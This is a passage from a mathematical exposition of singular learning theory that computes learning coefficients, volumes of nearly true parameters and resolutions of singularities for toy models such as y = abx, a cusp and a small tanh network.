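The determinant is 4(b²a² − ab·ab), which is zero at every parameter, so the model is not regular for any true function it contains, including nonzero ones.

The matrix has rank 1 everywhere except at the origin, where it has rank 0. The vector (b, a) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2(a² + b²), and (a, −b) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. The second eigenvalue is zero because moving along (a, −b) raises a by a small percentage and lowers b by the same percentage, so the product ab stays the same to first order.

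Suzuki and colleagues find the same kind of null direction in their model of test results. Multiplying every item's discrimination by a constant, and dividing every difficulty and ability by the same constant, leaves the answer probabilities unchanged.

Rescaling leaves the origin fixed, so it doesn't explain why the Fisher matrix is zero there. The matrix depends only on first derivatives of f, which are zero at the origin because changing a has no effect on the product ab when b = 0, and changing b has no effect when a = 0. Changing both together does affect the product, but only to second order.

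### Reading off the exponents

The potential a²b² has normal crossing form, with a nonvanishing factor of 1. Each parameter appears to the power 2, so k = (1, 1). The prior has constant density 1/4 and we have not changed coordinates, so h = (0, 0). Both coordinates give the same ratio,

(h_j+1)/(2k_j) = (0+1)/(2·1) = 1/2.

The smallest value is therefore λ = 1/2, and m = 2 because both coordinates have this value. For tied coordinates, the constant in the volume law is λ^(m−1)/(m−1)!, which is 1/2 here. So V(ε) should be close to ½√ε log(1/ε) when ε is very small.

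### The exact volume

The signs of a and b don't affect a²b², so each quarter of the square contains the same share of nearly true parameters. We therefore only need to find the area of the part of the unit square where ab ≤ s, with s = √ε.

When a is at most s, every b between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition, which contributes an area of s. When a is larger than s, b can be at most s/a. Integrating s/a from s to 1 gives s log(1/s). Adding the two areas and replacing s by √ε,

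V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), for ε between 0 and 1.

The second term is exactly what the rule predicts. The first term is smaller by a factor of ½ log(1/ε). This factor grows so slowly as ε shrinks that the true volume is still 14 per cent larger than the prediction at ε = 10⁻⁶.

We can also check the formula for V(ε) against printed statistical tables. If a is uniform on [−1, 1], then −log(a²) has a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. Since a and b are independent, −log K has a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom, and V(ε) is the probability that such a variable is at least log(1/ε). According to the tables, it exceeds 9.49 with probability 5 per cent. Setting log(1/ε) = 9.49 gives ε = 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the formula gives V(ε) = 0.050 there too.

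### The zeta function

The integral of K^z against the prior splits into two identical factors:

ζ(z) = ∫₀¹ a^(2z) da · ∫₀¹ b^(2z) db = 1/(2z+1)².

Its only pole is at z = −1/2, and the pole is double. This confirms that λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

We can also get from the volume to the zeta function through the density v(t) = V′(t). Differentiating the exact volume gives

v(t) = log(1/t) / (4√t).

The integral of t^z v(t) from 0 to 1 is 1/(4(z + ½)²), which equals 1/(2z+1)², as it should. For K in normal crossing form, Watanabe gives a general formula for the leading term of v(t) as t shrinks. When all the coordinates tie and the weight is uniform on the unit cube, the term's constant is 1/(2^m (m−1)! k₁⋯k_m), or 1/4 in this example. So for y = abx the leading term is the whole density. The extra √ε in V(ε) appears only when we integrate v(t).

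### Three models compared

Two simpler models, again with zero as the true function, help to interpret these numbers. One is the regular two-parameter model y = ax₁ + bx₂ with uncorrelated inputs, for which K = a² + b². The other is the one-parameter model y = cx, for which K = c².

| Model | λ | m | V(ε) | ε = 10⁻² | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = abx | 1/2 | 2 | √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 0.330 | 0.0561 | 0.00791 |
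| y = ax₁ + bx₂ | 1 | 1 | πε/4 | 0.00785 | 0.0000785 | 0.000000785 |
| y = cx | 1/2 | 1 | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The model y = abx has 42 times as much prior probability within ε = 10⁻² of the truth as the regular two-parameter model, about 700 times as much within 10⁻⁴, and about 10,000 times as much within 10⁻⁶. The share of the prior within 10⁻⁶ of the truth for y = abx is 0.8 per cent, the same as the share within 10⁻² for the regular model.

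*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that a larger volume allows greater compression. At ε = 10⁻⁶, singling out the nearly true region takes about 20 bits for the regular model, 10 for y = cx and 7 for y = abx.

y = abx needs fewer bits than y = cx, even though the two models contain exactly the same functions (ab and c both range from −1 to 1) and have the same λ. The difference comes from the prior. If a and b are uniform, their product c = ab has density ½ log(1/|c|), which is infinite at c = 0, whereas a uniform prior on c has density ½ everywhere.

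For y = w³x, the prior density of the slope grows like a power near zero, which lowers λ. For y = abx, the density grows like a logarithm, which is slower than any power, so λ stays at 1/2 and m rises from 1 to 2.

The table also shows how hard it can be to measure λ from volumes. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) defines λ so that raising the tolerance ε by a factor c raises the volume by a factor c^λ. Each step to the right lowers ε by a factor of 100. The volume falls by a factor of exactly 100 for the regular model and exactly 10 for y = cx, giving λ = 1 and λ = 1/2. For y = abx it falls by a factor of 5.9 and then 7.1, which would suggest λ = 0.39 and λ = 0.43.

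This is the slow convergence that a logarithmic factor causes. For y = abx the exact slope of log V against log ε is

½ − 1/(2 + log(1/ε)),

and it comes within 0.01 of 1/2 only when ε is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The scaling by c^λ is exact only when m = 1. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* includes the logarithm in its global volume law but omits it from the local one. For y = abx, that omission is harmless at every true parameter except the origin.

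### Why a thin cross is larger than a small disc

For the regular model, the parameters with K ≤ ε form a disc of radius √ε. For y = abx, they form a cross-shaped region where |ab| ≤ √ε. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the disc has radius 0.01, while each arm of the cross is 1 long and extends 0.01 to either side of its axis at the edge of the square.

If ε falls by a factor of 100, the disc becomes ten times smaller in both directions and loses 99 per cent of its area, which corresponds to λ = 1. The arms of the cross become ten times thinner but no shorter. If their width were uniform, the cross would lose only about 90 per cent of its area, which corresponds to λ = 1/2.

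The arms get wider towards the centre. At a distance r from the centre, an arm extends √ε/r to either side of its axis. For ε = 10⁻⁴, this is 0.01 at the edge of the square, 0.02 halfway in and 0.1 at r = 0.1. At r = 0.1, the arm is as wide as the smaller central square where |a| and |b| are at most 0.1, and every parameter in that square is nearly true. For general ε, the corresponding distance is r = ε^(1/4).

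The total volume is the sum of the central square and the arms outside it:

- The central square contributes √ε.
- The two horizontal arms together contribute ¼√ε log(1/ε).
- The two vertical arms contribute the same amount.

At ε = 10⁻⁴, the central square has volume 0.0100 and the rest of the cross has volume 0.0230 along each axis, for a total of 0.0561, as in the table. The central square alone has 127 times the volume of the regular model's disc. Two strips of constant half-width 0.01 would have a total volume of 0.0199, so the widening makes the cross almost three times as large.

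The widening also explains the logarithm. Halving the distance from the centre doubles the width of an arm, so the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5 has the same area as the stretch from 0.5 to 1. Each further halving adds the same area, until the arm reaches the central square. The number of halvings is proportional to log(1/ε).

### Why counting parameters fails

The model y = abx has whole lines of true parameters, and K is constant along them. So λ is not 1, half the number of parameters, as it would be if K rose quadratically in every direction from a single true parameter.

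A general result that Watanabe lists rules out λ = 1 for y = abx. If all the second derivatives of K vanish at a true parameter where the prior is positive, then λ is less than d/2. The origin is such a parameter for y = abx, and d = 2.

In this example, λ has a sharper upper bound of 1/2. Since a²b² is at most (a² + b²)²/4, every parameter within a distance √2 · ε^(1/4) of the origin has K ≤ ε. For small ε, the disc of that radius fits inside the square. Its area is 2π√ε, and dividing by the area of the square gives a prior probability of (π/2)√ε. V(ε) is at least this large, which gives the bound. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the disc has a radius of 0.14, compared with 0.01 for the regular model.

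In model selection, replacing λ with d/2, half the parameter count, over-penalises a singular model's log marginal likelihood. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) gives the excess penalty as (d/2 − λ) log n for n observations. For y = abx this is ½ log n, and ignoring the multiplicity adds another log log n.

### Why the Fisher rank fails at the origin

Half the rank of the Fisher matrix gives the wrong λ for y = w³x, but for y = abx it is correct at every true parameter except the origin. On the rest of the cross the rank is 1, which gives the correct value, λ = 1/2. At the origin the rank is 0, which would give λ = 0.

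For y = abx, V(ε) shrinks roughly like √ε, including in a small neighbourhood of the origin. The learning coefficient there is therefore not zero, because a coefficient of zero would mean that V(ε) does not shrink like any positive power of ε. Rank zero means only that K has no quadratic part at the origin, and K still rises through its fourth-order term a²b².

Half the rank of the Fisher matrix at a true parameter is a lower bound on the local learning coefficient λ. If the rank is r, we can choose coordinates near that parameter in which K is a sum of r squares plus a nonnegative function of the remaining coordinates. These terms share no coordinates, so their values of λ add. The squares contribute r/2, and the remaining function contributes a nonnegative amount that the rank does not determine. At the origin of y = abx, r is zero and the remaining function is a²b², which contributes the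 whole 1/2.

Suzuki and colleagues find exactly such a correction for their model of test results. The local learning coefficient at a true parameter P is

λ(P) = (rank I(P) + S(P))/2,

where S(P) is the number of items with zero discrimination and a difficulty equal to the ability of every respondent. In the earlier case of one item and one respondent, where a²b² can replace K, S = 1 and the rank is 0 at the origin. On the rest of the cross S = 0 and the rank is 1. The formula gives 1/2 in both cases.

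The error from using the rank alone can be arbitrarily large. With one respondent and M items, each with a true probability of 1/2 for a correct answer, the potential near the origin is comparable to a₁²b₁² + … + a_M²b_M². Suzuki and colleagues show that the local learning coefficient at the origin is M/2, with multiplicity M + 1. The Fisher matrix there is zero for every M, so half its rank is 0, which is too low by M/2. Half the number of parameters is M, twice the correct value.

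## How can the rule apply when K is not a monomial?

The potential of a regular two-parameter model, K = a² + b², is a sum, so the rule for monomials does not cover it directly. But new coordinates can turn it into a monomial, and the rule then applies if the weight includes the Jacobian of the coordinate change. The same method works for every analytic K, although suitable coordinates can be very hard to find.

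### The blow-up of a² + b²

Put a = u and b = uv. The new coordinate v = b/a is the slope of the line from the origin to (a, b). In these coordinates

K = u² + u²v² = u²(1 + v²).

The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so K has normal crossing form, with k = 1 for u and k = 0 for v. The Jacobian determinant is u, so the weight contains a factor |u| and h = 1. The rule gives λ = (1+1)/2 = 1, which agrees with the value obtained from the area of the disc.

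Omitting the Jacobian would make h zero and λ equal to 1/2. That value is correct for a different prior, one that is uniform in u and v. In the original coordinates, this prior has a density proportional to 1/|a|, so it puts much more probability close to the origin.

The slope v grows without limit near the line a = 0, so we use these coordinates only where |b| ≤ |a| and swap the roles of a and b in the rest of the square. A region with its own coordinates is called a chart. The two charts are mirror images, so both give λ = 1.

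The charts also reproduce the constant in V(ε). For a given v, K ≤ ε means u² ≤ ε/(1 + v²), and the integral of |u| over these values of u is ε/(1 + v²). Integrating over v from −1 to 1 gives πε/2. With the prior density of 1/4, each chart contributes πε/8, and the total is πε/4, as before.

Algebraic geometers call this substitution a blow-up of the origin. It sends the whole line u = 0 to the origin and is one-to-one everywhere else (Fadinger-Held and Windisch, 2026, *Estimation of calculation errors and resolution of singularities*). Each point of that line corresponds to a direction in which one can leave the origin.

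In d dimensions, put w₁ = u and w_j = uv_j for the other coordinates. Then

w₁² + … + w_d² = u²(1 + v₂² + … + v_d²),

and the Jacobian is |u|^(d−1). With k = 1 and h = d − 1, the rule gives λ = d/2, so the regular value is a case of the monomial rule. In most regular models K is only approximately quadratic, but this makes no difference. The cubic and higher terms contain at least u³, so after we take out u² they vanish at u = 0 and leave the remaining factor positive there.

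### The cusp

The model y = (a² − b³)x, again with true function zero, has the potential K = (a² − b³)². Its true set is the curve a² = b³. The two branches, a = b^(3/2) and a = −b^(3/2), meet at the origin in a sharp point called a cusp.

At any other point of the curve, a² − b³ has a nonzero gradient, so it can serve as a local coordinate. K is the square of this coordinate, so the local learning coefficient is 1/2. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note more generally that the k-th power of such a function has threshold 1/k.

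At the origin the gradient vanishes, and we need a substitution. Put b = u² and a = u³v, with u ≥ 0. Then

K = (u⁶v² − u⁶)² = u¹²(v² − 1)²,

and the Jacobian is 2u⁴. For u we have k = 6 and h = 4, so its ratio is (4+1)/12 = 5/12. The factor (v² − 1)² vanishes at v = 1 and v = −1, which are the two branches of the curve. Near v = 1 the coordinate v − 1 appears squared and the Jacobian contains no power of it, so its ratio is 1/2. The same holds near v = −1. The local learning coefficient at the origin is therefore 5/12, with multiplicity 1, and this is also the global value.

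That conclusion depends on the regions that the substitution misses. It covers no points with b < 0, because u² is never negative, and v is unbounded near the line b = 0. Suppose that we use it only where |a| ≤ 2b^(3/2), so that |v| ≤ 2. Two more charts then cover the rest:

- Where b is negative and |a| ≤ 2|b|^(3/2), put b = −u² and a = u³v. Then K = u¹²(v² + 1)², with Jacobian 2u⁴.
- Where |a| ≥ 2|b|^(3/2), put a = u³ and b = u²v. Then K = u¹²(1 − v³)², with Jacobian 3u⁴. In this region |v³| is at most 1/4, so the bracket is never zero.

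Both charts give 5/12 again. The missing regions add to the constant in V(ε) and leave the exponent alone.

We can check the result without charts by rescaling. The condition K ≤ ε means |a² − b³| ≤ √ε. If we write a = ε^(1/4)α and b = ε^(1/6)β, it becomes |α² − β³| ≤ 1, which no longer involves ε. The region this describes extends to infinity along two strips, but they narrow fast enough that its total area is finite, about 7.96. Changing back to a and b multiplies areas by ε^(1/4) · ε^(1/6) = ε^(5/12). With the prior density of 1/4, V(ε) ≈ 1.99 ε^(5/12) for very small ε.

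The equation a² = b³ suggests the powers 2 and 3 in the substitution. Repeated blow-ups lead to the same answer without a guess. The first one, a = a₁b, gives

a² − b³ = b²(a₁² − b).

The curve b = a₁² is smooth but tangent to the line b = 0. A second blow-up produces three lines through one point, and a third separates them. In one of the resulting charts, a = u³w and b = u²w, so K = u¹²w⁴(1 − w)² and the Jacobian is |u⁴w|.

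Benito, Faber and Smith (2013), in *Measuring Singularities with Frobenius*, list the powers that appear along each new line. Squaring a² − b³ to get K doubles its powers, which gives these ratios:

| Where K vanishes | Power in a² − b³ | Power in the Jacobian | Ratio for K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line from the first blow-up | 2 | 1 | 2/4 = 1/2 |
| Line from the second blow-up | 3 | 2 | 3/6 = 1/2 |
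| Line from the third blow-up | 6 | 4 | 5/12 |
| The curve a² = b³ itself | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Benito and colleagues work over the complex numbers, where the threshold of a² − b³ is 5/6. Halving it gives the right λ here, but real and complex thresholds can differ. For example, a² + b² + c² has real threshold 3/2, the regular value for three parameters, but complex threshold 1, because its complex zeros form a surface while its only real zero is the origin. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (2026) points out that one resolution is enough to compute both thresholds. For the real one, we count only the places where K vanishes at real points, and all four rows of the table qualify.

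### Hironaka's theorem

Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist. Watanabe applies the theorem to a nonnegative analytic function K on a closed, bounded parameter region. It gives an analytic map w = g(u) to this region from a d-dimensional manifold, a space that looks like ordinary d-dimensional space near each of its points. Around every point of the manifold there are local coordinates in which both K(g(u)) and the weight φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| have normal crossing form, where |g′(u)| is the Jacobian. Lin explains that resolving the product of K and the prior gives one map that works for both.

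Two further properties make the theorem useful for volumes. Outside the true set g is one-to-one, so no region of positive volume counts twice. The map is also proper, meaning that the points it sends into a closed, bounded set themselves form a closed, bounded set. Finitely many charts therefore cover everything, and

λ = the smallest (h_j+1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates in all charts,

m = the largest number of coordinates that attain this value in a single chart.

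The map g is not unique, but λ and m do not depend on which g we choose, because V(ε) is defined without using g.

Different charts can give different values. In *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, Kurumadani (2024) studies the number of heads when one of two coins is chosen at random and tossed twice. The three parameters are the two coins' biases and the probability of choosing the first coin, and every toss is actually fair. Near the parameter where both coins are fair and equally likely to be chosen, K is close to a² + 8b⁴ in suitable coordinates. The third parameter only changes the coefficients slightly.

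Substituting b = ab′ gives a² times a positive factor, with Jacobian |a|, so this chart has the value 1. Substituting a = ba′ gives b²(a′² + 8b²). The factor in parentheses is still a sum that vanishes at a′ = b = 0, so this chart needs another blow-up, and both of the resulting charts have the value 3/4. The local learning coefficient is the minimum over all the charts, 3/4, so stopping after the first chart would have given the wrong value, 1. The minimum agrees with adding 1/2 for a² and 1/4 for b⁴.

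A small neural network needs a less obvious substitution. Watanabe, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines*, considers the model y = a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx) with true function zero. The power series of tanh has only odd terms, so the prediction depends on the parameters through ab + cd, ab³ + cd³, ab⁵ + cd⁵ and so on. The first two expressions control the rest. For example,

ab⁵ + cd⁵ = (b² + d²)(ab³ + cd³) − b²d²(ab + cd).

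Near the origin K is therefore within constant factors of (ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)². Watanabe's substitution, with the letters changed, is a = p, b = qs(q² − r), c = prs and d = q. It turns ab + cd into pq³s, and ab³ + cd³ into the same monomial times another factor. The sum of squares becomes

p²q⁶s² [1 + (r + s²(q² − r)³)²],

with Jacobian |pq³s|. The ratios are 1 for p, 4/6 for q and 1 for s, so λ = 2/3 and m = 1. Half the number of parameters is 2.

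### Why λ is at most d/2

We can bound λ from above without any resolution. Let w₀ be a true parameter in the interior of the parameter region, where the prior is continuous and positive. K has its minimum value, zero, at w₀, so its first derivatives vanish there. By Taylor's theorem, some constant c satisfies

K(w) ≤ c |w − w₀|²

for all w near w₀. Every parameter within a distance √(ε/c) of w₀ therefore has K ≤ ε. The volume of this ball is a constant times ε^(d/2), and the prior density inside it is bounded below by a positive number. V(ε) is at least a constant times ε^(d/2), so λ ≤ d/2.

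Both conditions on w₀ are necessary. Two of the earlier one-parameter examples have λ = 1, although d/2 = 1/2. In one, the coin always lands tails, so the true parameter is at the end of the interval. In the other, K = w² and the prior density is |w|, which is zero at the true parameter.

A sharper bound is available if the Fisher matrix at w₀ has rank r below d. K is then, as before, a sum of r squares plus a nonnegative function of the other d − r coordinates, and that function has no quadratic part. It has no cubic part either, since a leading cubic term would make it negative on one side of w₀. It is therefore at most a constant times the fourth power of the distance, and the same argument with balls gives it a value of at most (d − r)/4. Adding r/2 for the squares,

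λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

Graziani proves this inequality for polynomial networks, after subtracting from d the dimensions that come from symmetries. At the origin of y = abx, where r = 0, the bound is 1/2, which is the exact value. At the origin of the cusp, the bound is also 1/2, but the true value is 5/12.

### Why the coordinates are hard to find

Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a normal crossing form exists but doesn't directly explain how to construct one (*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026). General algorithms exist, but the computation they require grows enormously with the number of parameters. *Effective resolution of singularities* (Bierstone, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2025) derives explicit bounds on the size of the result. These bounds depend far more on the dimension n than on the degree of the polynomials, and the algorithm can involve up to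 n + 3 levels of nested recursion.

Blowing up the wrong set may achieve nothing. Take K = a² + b² in a model with a third, idle parameter c, and blow up the origin of the three-dimensional space. In the chart c = u, a = ua′, b = ub′,

K = u²(a′² + b′²).

The original sum remains after this step, and it reappears however many times the step is repeated. Blowing up the line a = b = 0 instead works immediately. The same difficulty arises in Kurumadani's coin example, because if both coins are fair, the probability of choosing each one has no effect. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) notes that it is often unclear whether a procedure will finish on a given polynomial, and gives a procedure that provably finishes for sums of products.

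Lin describes finding the right starting point, the true parameters with the smallest local learning coefficient, as a hard problem in itself.

For two parameters the problem is now largely solved. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give the first algorithm that computes the local threshold exactly for every polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. It uses the Newton polygon instead of resolution. To draw the polygon, one marks the point (i, j) for each term aⁱbʲ of K, adds the quadrant above and to the right of each point, and takes the convex hull. If K passes a test on repeated factors, the threshold is 1/δ, where (δ, δ) is the point at which the diagonal i = j enters the polygon. The cusp potential a⁴ − 2a²b³ + b⁶ passes this test, and its marked points lie on the line i/4 + j/6 = 1, so δ = 12/5 and λ = 5/12.

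The potential (a − b)² fails the test. Its polygon has δ = 1, which would give a threshold of 1, but the correct threshold is 1/2. Replacing a by a + b turns the potential into a², for which the method gives the correct value. The algorithm searches for such replacements. The main achievement of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues is a bound on how many it has to try.

The rule has been applied to two-parameter networks that reuse one weight matrix in every layer and square the output between layers. For networks with one to five layers, the local learning coefficient at the origin is 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124, respectively. A standard sampling method underestimates all five values, by 10 per cent for one layer and 75 per cent for five. The comparison used only one choice of sampling settings. Such estimates are sensitive to these settings, so better ones might reduce the errors.

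With more parameters, exact values usually come from the structure of a particular family. Fadinger-Held and Windisch study a polynomial in 2n variables that measures the error from incorrectly averaging a car's fuel economy over n journeys. They use computer algebra to find its threshold for n = 2, 3 and 4, and conjecture the threshold for larger n.

*Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* has a formula for models in which r parameters affect the log ratio to first order and the other d − r only to order s. If these effects are linearly independent,

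λ = ½ (r + (d − r)/s)

at the parameter in question. Each parameter of the second kind thus counts as 1/s of an ordinary one. For a² + 8b⁴, with d = 2, r = 1 and s = 2, the formula gives 3/4 again.

Graziani finds the exact value of λ for polynomial networks whose Fisher matrix has, at every true parameter, the largest rank that the symmetries allow. For these networks, λ is half the number of parameters left after removing the symmetries. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) covers models that explain correlated measurements by a few hidden factors.

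For networks with one hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives an upper bound on 2λ that is found by counting items. Each item has a size equal to one of the powers that occur in the series of the activation function. Items are taken smallest first, with fractions allowed, and the number taken is the bound. When the true function is zero, the total size of the items can be at most the number of weights entering the hidden units, and the number of weights leaving those units limits how many items can be taken.

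For Watanabe's tanh network, the bound on 2λ is the number of terms that can be counted before their degrees add up to 2, starting from the lowest degree. There is one term of each odd degree, so we count the term of degree 1 and a third of the term of degree 3. This gives 2λ ≤ 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, or λ ≤ 2/3, which is the exact value. The bound agrees with the known exact values whenever the network has a single input, but with two or more inputs it is sometimes too high.

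## Is it the crossing or the redundancy that lowers the value?

The redundancy of y = abx accounts for the entire drop in λ from 1 to 1/2. The prediction depends only on the product ab, so a whole curve of parameters gives the same function. When the true function is zero, this curve crosses itself at the origin, but the crossing adds only the logarithm in V(ε). We can separate the two effects by choosing a true function for which the curve does not cross itself.

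### A true slope other than zero

Suppose that the true function is c₀x, where c₀ lies between −1 and 1 and is not zero. The potential is then

K(a,b) = (ab − c₀)².

The true set is the hyperbola ab = c₀. Its two branches are smooth curves that lie in opposite quarters of the square and never meet.

Near any point of the hyperbola, u = ab − c₀ can replace b as a coordinate, because ∂u/∂b = a is nonzero there. In the coordinates a and u, the potential is u², and the weight is smooth and positive. The rule with k = 1 and h = 0 gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Where the hyperbola ends at an edge of the square, the edge only removes parameters from the neighbourhood, so it cannot lower the local learning coefficient.

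So λ is 1/2 here without any crossing. For c₀ = 1/2 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the nearly true parameters have prior probability 0.00693, which is 88 times the corresponding probability for the regular two-parameter model y = ax₁ + bx₂.

Kurumadani gives another kind of product model, in which the outcome is +1 or −1, the log odds of +1 are (a + 1)(b + 1), and the true log odds are 1. The true set is again a smooth curve. Near the origin, Kurumadani replaces a with the coordinate a + b/(b + 1), which is zero exactly on the curve. The log odds change at a nonzero rate as this coordinate moves away from zero, so K behaves like the square of the coordinate and the local learning coefficient is 1/2.

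The same reasoning gives a general bound. If the true set is smooth near some interior parameter, the local learning coefficient is at most d₁/2, where d₁ is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set, and so counts only directions off the set. This is a result of Watanabe's that Kurumadani sharpens. If only r of these d₁ directions affect the log ratio to first order, and the rest affect it only to order s, the formula for semi-regular models applies with d₁ in place of d, under suitable independence conditions. For y = abx the true set is a curve in a plane, so d₁ = 1 and λ is at most 1/2 whatever the true slope.

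The value 1/2 also agrees with Graziani's result for polynomial networks of the largest possible rank, where λ is half that rank. The derivative of ab is (b, a), which has rank 1 everywhere on the hyperbola.

An even simpler redundant model is y = (a + b)x. Its true set is a straight line for every true slope strictly between −2 and 2, so it never has a crossing. With true function zero, K = (a + b)² and

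V(ε) = √ε − ε/4, for ε up to 4.

Again λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

### Local values along the cross

When the true function is zero, the true set of y = abx consists of the two axes, which cross at the origin. Near a true parameter (a₀, 0) with a₀ ≠ 0, the factor a² in K is close to a₀² and does not vanish, so only the factor b² matters for the learning coefficient. The same holds on the other axis with a and b exchanged. At the origin both factors vanish, so both coordinates enter the calculation.

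| True parameter | K nearby | Local λ | Local m |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a₀, 0), a₀ ≠ 0 | about a₀²b² | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, b₀), b₀ ≠ 0 | about b₀²a² | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | a²b² | 1/2 | 2 |

The local learning coefficient is 1/2 along the whole cross, including its centre. Only the multiplicity changes.

We can also remove the crossing by cutting a small square out of the prior. Let the square consist of the parameters with |a| and |b| at most δ. For ε up to δ⁴, the volume of nearly true parameters splits into

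- inside the square: √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε) − 2 log(1/δ)),
- outside the square: 2√ε log(1/δ).

The part outside the square is an exact multiple of √ε, so if the prior excluded the square, λ would still be 1/2 but m would fall to 1.

The volume inside the square contains the logarithm, and for extremely small ε it is almost all of the total, however small δ is. But its share grows slowly as ε shrinks. With δ = 0.1, 82 per cent of the nearly true probability lies outside the square at ε = 10⁻⁴, 45 per cent at 10⁻⁸ and still 19 per cent at 10⁻²⁰.

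A neighbourhood of (0.3, 0) must exclude the origin to count as local. Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient with a closed ball around the chosen parameter. A ball of radius 0.5 around (0.3, 0) contains the origin and gives m = 2, while a ball of radius 0.2 excludes it and gives m = 1. Both give λ = 1/2.

λ does not change at the origin, even though the rank of the Fisher matrix drops from 1 to 0 there. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, study networks in which every parameter is singular because of redundancy, and call the parameters where the rank drops further the "most singular ones". They argue that learning favours these parameters because the local learning coefficient is half the rank. This formula assumes the quadratic approximation to K is exact, and it fails at the origin of y = abx. Bayesian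 learning does favour the origin over the arms, but only by a logarithmic factor.

### Why a crossing of coordinate planes cannot lower λ

The values along the cross illustrate a general fact about potentials in normal crossing form. As before, λ_j = (h_j+1)/(2k_j). For each coordinate w_j with k_j > 0, the sheet of w_j is the part of the true set where w_j is zero and every other coordinate in K is nonzero. The sheets of a²b² are the two axes without the origin.

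Take any true parameter P inside the box.

1. As before, only the coordinates that are zero at P count. The local learning coefficient is the smallest λ_j among those with k_j > 0, and the local multiplicity is the number of coordinates that attain it.
2. On the sheet of w_j only one such coordinate is zero, so the local learning coefficient there is λ_j and the multiplicity is 1.
3. The sheets that meet at P are exactly those of the coordinates in step 1. The local learning coefficient at P is therefore the smallest of the values on these sheets.

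Dividing the true set according to which coordinates vanish gives a stratification, whose pieces are called strata. The proof shows that the local pair (λ, m) is constant on each stratum.

Even the logarithm appears only when sheets tie for the smallest value. In the earlier example w₁²w₂⁴, the value is 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0 and 1/4 on the line w₂ = 0. At the origin, where the lines cross, the value is 1/4 with multiplicity 1, the same as on the rest of the line w₂ = 0, so the crossing changes neither number.

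Lin orders the pairs (λ, m) by increasing λ and, when λ is equal, by decreasing m. The pair for the whole parameter space is the first of the local pairs in this order. For y = abx with true function zero, this is the pair (1/2, 2) at the origin, so in this limited sense the crossing is the most important point of the true set.

One half of the argument holds for every analytic K when the prior is positive. Any neighbourhood of an interior true parameter P contains small neighbourhoods of the other true parameters close to P, so it contains at least as large a volume of nearly true parameters as they do. The local learning coefficient at P is therefore never higher than at true parameters sufficiently close to it. A singular point of the true set can have the same coefficient as its neighbours or a lower one.

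### Singular points that do lower λ

The proof needs coordinates in which K is already a monomial. Three lines through one point of a plane cannot all be coordinate lines, and there the conclusion fails. The model y = ab(a − b)x with true function zero has the potential

K = a²b²(a − b)²,

which vanishes on the lines a = 0, b = 0 and a = b. Away from the origin the local learning coefficient is 1/2 on each line. At the origin, the blow-up a = u, b = uv gives K = u⁶v²(1 − v)² with Jacobian |u|, and the ratio for u is (1+1)/6 = 1/3.

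If we apply the same blow-up to a²b², which does not need one, we get u⁴v² with Jacobian |u|. The ratio for u is (1+1)/4 = 1/2, the same as the value on the axes. Two lines can therefore cross at a point without lowering λ, but adding a third line through that point lowers it.

The cusp in the model y = (a² − b³)x is another singular point. Its local learning coefficient is 5/12, lower than the 1/2 on the rest of the true set. Redundancy explains the 1/2, as it does for y = abx. The further reduction to 5/12 comes from the shape of K at the cusp.

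The sizes of the nearly true regions explain why the two cases differ. Along a smooth part of either true set, the nearly true strip has an area proportional to ε^(1/2). The central square at the crossing of y = abx also has an area proportional to ε^(1/2).

Near the cusp, the earlier rescaling gives a box with area proportional to ε^(5/12). For very small ε, this box is larger than a strip of area ε^(1/2). But the ratio of their areas grows only as ε^(−1/12), so ε must fall by a factor of 10¹² for the ratio to increase tenfold.

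For three lines through a point, the corresponding square has sides proportional to ε^(1/6) and area proportional to ε^(1/3).

### The logarithm as a preference for small slopes

We can explain the logarithm for y = abx without referring to the shape of the true set. The potential depends on a and b only through the slope c = ab, so V(ε) is the prior probability that c lies within √ε of the true slope c₀. We therefore need only the prior density of c, which we stated earlier without deriving it.

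Fix a first. Since b is uniform on [−1, 1], the product ab is uniform between −|a| and |a|, with density 1/(2|a|). A given slope c is possible only if |a| is at least |c|. Averaging over |a|, which is uniform on [0, 1], gives the density

p(c) = ∫ da/(2a), from |c| to 1, = −½ log|c|.

The density is infinite at c = 0 because, when a is small, the slope c is close to zero for every value of b. The density is zero at c = 1 and c = −1. It exceeds the uniform density of ½ when |c| is below 1/e, or about 0.37, and is less than ½ when |c| is larger. About 74 per cent of the prior probability lies where |c| < 0.37.

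If c₀ is not zero, the density near c₀ is approximately constant for small ε. The interval has length 2√ε, so

V(ε) ≈ √ε log(1/|c₀|).

If c₀ is zero, the density is not approximately constant on any interval around the true slope. Integrating it from −√ε to √ε reproduces the exact volume, including its logarithm.

| True slope c₀ | λ | m | V(ε), ε = 10⁻⁴ | V(ε), ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.0561 | 0.00791 |
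| 0.01 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0491 | 0.00461 |
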